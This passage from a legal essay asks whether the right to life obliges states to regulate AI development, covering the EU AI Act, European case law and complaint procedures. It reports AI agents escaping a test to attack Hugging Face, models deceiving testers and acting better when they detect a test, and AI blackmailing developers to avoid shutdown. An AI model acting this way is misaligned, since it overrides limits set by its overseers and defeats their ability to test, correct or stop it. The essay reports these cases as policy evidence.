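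The intrusion shows that AI agents can leave a test and attack a real organisation without anyone telling them to, though it does not show that AI will exterminate humanity. If the target had been a hospital network or a power grid, people could have died, even though the agents were only trying to understand a scoring system. General Comment 36 says that states should prepare, where necessary, for massive cyberattacks that disrupt essential services. A government that has read the reports on this incident can hardly call a similar, deadly attack unforeseeable.

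In UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that the most advanced models have deceived people in tests and can recognise when they are being tested. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often it would happen in normal use. But they do weaken a state's excuse for relying on a company's own tests, because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

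A threat to life from AI-driven attacks on essential services has therefore been reasonably foreseeable since at least the summer of 2026. Whether extinction is reasonably foreseeable is arguable, and a state could deny it in good faith. Many of the same precautions help against both threats, which makes this difference less important. For example, a laboratory that can keep its AI agents inside a test environment has also made it harder for a more dangerous system to escape.

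### Volker Türk's warnings

On 7 September, Türk told the Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' concerns that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". He called for "cast iron guarantees" of safety, agreed red lines and independent verification. His spokeswoman cited the Hugging Face intrusion as a sign that AI's capabilities were outpacing its safeguards, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

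A week later he sent an open letter to states and AI companies. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026) reports that he listed life among the rights that unchecked AI development threatens. He called the industry's voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and said that the few states hosting the leading companies have "a particular obligation" to make those companies act responsibly. He asked these states to require incident reports, verify what models can do and make human-rights due diligence compulsory, but he did not ask for a ban on development.

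High Commissioner Türk's use of the word "obligation" does not settle the law, because interpreting the Covenant is the job of the Human Rights Committee, whose members do not answer to him. The General Assembly created his post in 1993 to promote and protect human rights. In the part of his speech about AI, he did not mention the Covenant or article 6. The United States is also unlikely to treat him as an authority, since it, like Russia, opposed his second term.

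His letter is more valuable as evidence that governments were warned. If an AI system causes deaths in 2028, a host government will find it hard to argue that it was never told of the danger.

According to *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of a report by his office, states should assess the human-rights impact of AI throughout its life cycle and should not deploy it in military and other high-risk settings when they cannot reduce the risks effectively. This advice applies precaution to deployment, although assessments throughout the life cycle would have to begin during development.

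### Benefits, science and too many rights

Druzin and colleagues quote several opponents of precaution. The law professor John McGinnis argues that regulating AI for existential risk would sacrifice certain and extraordinary benefits to prevent a disaster that experts don't agree is coming. He thinks governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of an American technology think tank, warn that precaution based on exaggerated fears would slow economic growth and social progress.

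The benefits of advanced AI also matter under the right to life. AI may help doctors find new drugs, and in 2021 UNESCO encouraged states to use it to protect life, for example by containing disease outbreaks. A state that banned all advanced AI might cause more deaths than it prevented. This is a reason to choose regulations carefully, but the work may still pose a foreseeable threat.

McGinnis's advice to wait for more knowledge is a good argument against strict rules that would be hard to reverse, but not against incident reports and outside testing, which are how a government would get that knowledge. His view also assumes there will be time to act later. Druzin and colleagues reply that there may be no proof of an irreversible catastrophe until it happens.

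Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a separate treaty from the same year as the Covenant, gives everyone a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and requires states to respect the freedom that scientific research needs. A developer could argue that requiring a licence to train AI violates this freedom.

The argument fails against reasonable safety rules, because the treaty allows states to limit these rights by law for the general welfare. The expert committee that monitors the treaty also endorsed the precautionary principle in its 2020 general comment on science. It wrote that states should act against harm that threatens human life or health, or is serious and effectively irreversible, before the science is fully certain, though precaution should not hold back progress without good reason. This is better support for precaution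 outside environmental law than most of the authorities already discussed. (China is a party to this treaty, but the United States has only signed it.)

Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar, objects to human rights as a frame for AI. As Druzin and colleagues summarise his view, human rights should no longer be the only way to assess harm to people, so that lawyers can use a wider range of protections. He has a point, because human-rights law addresses a state's violation of a particular person's right, and some of the worst things AI might do, such as gradually leaving humanity unable to make its own decisions, may not fit that pattern. However, the duty under article 6 is compatible with other protections. A government can meet it with safety laws, liability rules or export controls that never mention human rights, and the duty gives the government a reason to use them.

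The remaining worry is that applying the right to life to everything would weaken it. If AI research engages the right, car design, social media and cheap alcohol might too, and a right that covers every policy may not restrain any of them. Governments already accuse the Committee of exceeding its powers, and a vague finding about future AI would give them their strongest example yet.

The requirement of a reasonably foreseeable threat excludes most ordinary AI research, just as it excludes most chemistry courses. The risk of diluting the right to life is still a good reason for the Committee to begin with a narrow statement, for example about tests in which AI agents could attack essential services, and address extinction risk later.

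### Europe's rules against the Court's list

The table compares the duties that the European Court of Human Rights set out in *Öneryıldız* with the European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful models.

| What the European Court requires | What the AI Act provides | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The developer notifies the European Commission but needs no permission | Missing |
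| Rules on setting up | Research, testing and development before a model goes on the market are mostly exempt | Large gap |
| Rules on operation | The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce systemic risks | Largely met after release |
| Security | The developer must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks | Largely met after release |
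| Supervision | The Commission can demand information, test the model, and require its restriction or withdrawal | Met, if the Commission has enough experts |
| Information for the public | The developer must publish a summary of its training data, but not a full account of the dangers | Weak |
| Procedures for finding faults | The developer must report serious incidents, and independent scientists can alert the Commission | Largely met after release |
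| Penalties where justified | The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | Partly met; prosecutions depend on national law |

The Act regulates models well once they are on sale, but it regulates the work before that badly. The July intrusion happened during an evaluation. If a European company ran the same evaluation on an unreleased model, the Act would probably not require the company to keep the agents contained. The exemption for testing does not cover tests in "real world conditions", but that phrase seems to refer to planned trials outside a laboratory, not to a laboratory test that gets out of control.

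The European Union is not a party to the Covenant or the European Convention, so a complaint would have to be brought against one of its member states. If a company in France trained a very powerful model, France could answer that the Commission supervises such models and that France has only followed EU law. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the European Court presumed that a state complies with the Convention when it merely carries out its binding duties under EU law, unless the protection of Convention rights is manifestly deficient.

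That answer would not help France with testing before release. The Act does not regulate most of this work, so France is probably free to do so and could not blame EU law for its own lack of rules. The European Court would still allow France some choice of means, and might accept compulsory notice and inspections instead of a licence. But if France had no rules on containing dangerous tests, its position would be much weaker after July 2026 than before, because one such test has already failed publicly.

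### Where could anyone bring the case?

The leading AI companies are mostly in the United States and China, where a complaint would be hard to bring. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but has not joined the Optional Protocol, so individuals cannot bring complaints against the United States to the Human Rights Committee. When it ratified the Covenant, it also declared that the main articles are not self-executing, so people generally cannot enforce them in American courts without further legislation.

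The United States has accepted the article 41 procedure for complaints between states, so any other state that has accepted it may file a complaint against the United States. The Committee can only help the two governments reach a friendly settlement, so advocates who describe the procedure as a way to sue are too hopeful. If the governments don't settle, the Committee issues a short report of the facts without deciding whether anyone violated the Covenant.

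The Committee could also raise AI when it next reviews the American record. Its last review was in October 2023 and it works on an eight-year cycle, so the next is unlikely before 2031. Some of the disasters that people fear from AI could happen before then.

China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. As a signatory, it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it has no duty to carry out article 6. The Covenant applies in Hong Kong and Macau, and China reports to the Committee on both, but its leading AI firms are on the mainland. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life is also part of customary law, which binds China without any treaty. No complaints body can enforce that rule against China.

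Two other procedures cover one or both of the countries. The Human Rights Council reviews every member of the United Nations, including those that have not ratified the Covenant, but the United States refused to take part in its own review in 2025. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights accepts petitions against the United States under the American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man, which protects life. In 2005 a group of Inuit filed such a petition over American greenhouse-gas emissions. The Commission declined to process it because, it said, the petition lacked enough information to show a possible violation. A petition about a future AI system would face the same difficulty.

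Complaints are easier in France, where people can go to either the Committee or the European Court. People in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, can go only to the European Court because Britain has not joined the Protocol. Complainants in both countries would still have to use the national courts first and show that they are victims, so the first successful case is more likely to follow an accident than a warning about one.

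The General Assembly could avoid both the victim requirement and the need for American or Chinese consent by asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, as it did on nuclear weapons and climate change. A majority of states would have to support the request, and the opinion would not be binding. The question would also have to mention development, which the Assembly's question about nuclear weapons did not do.
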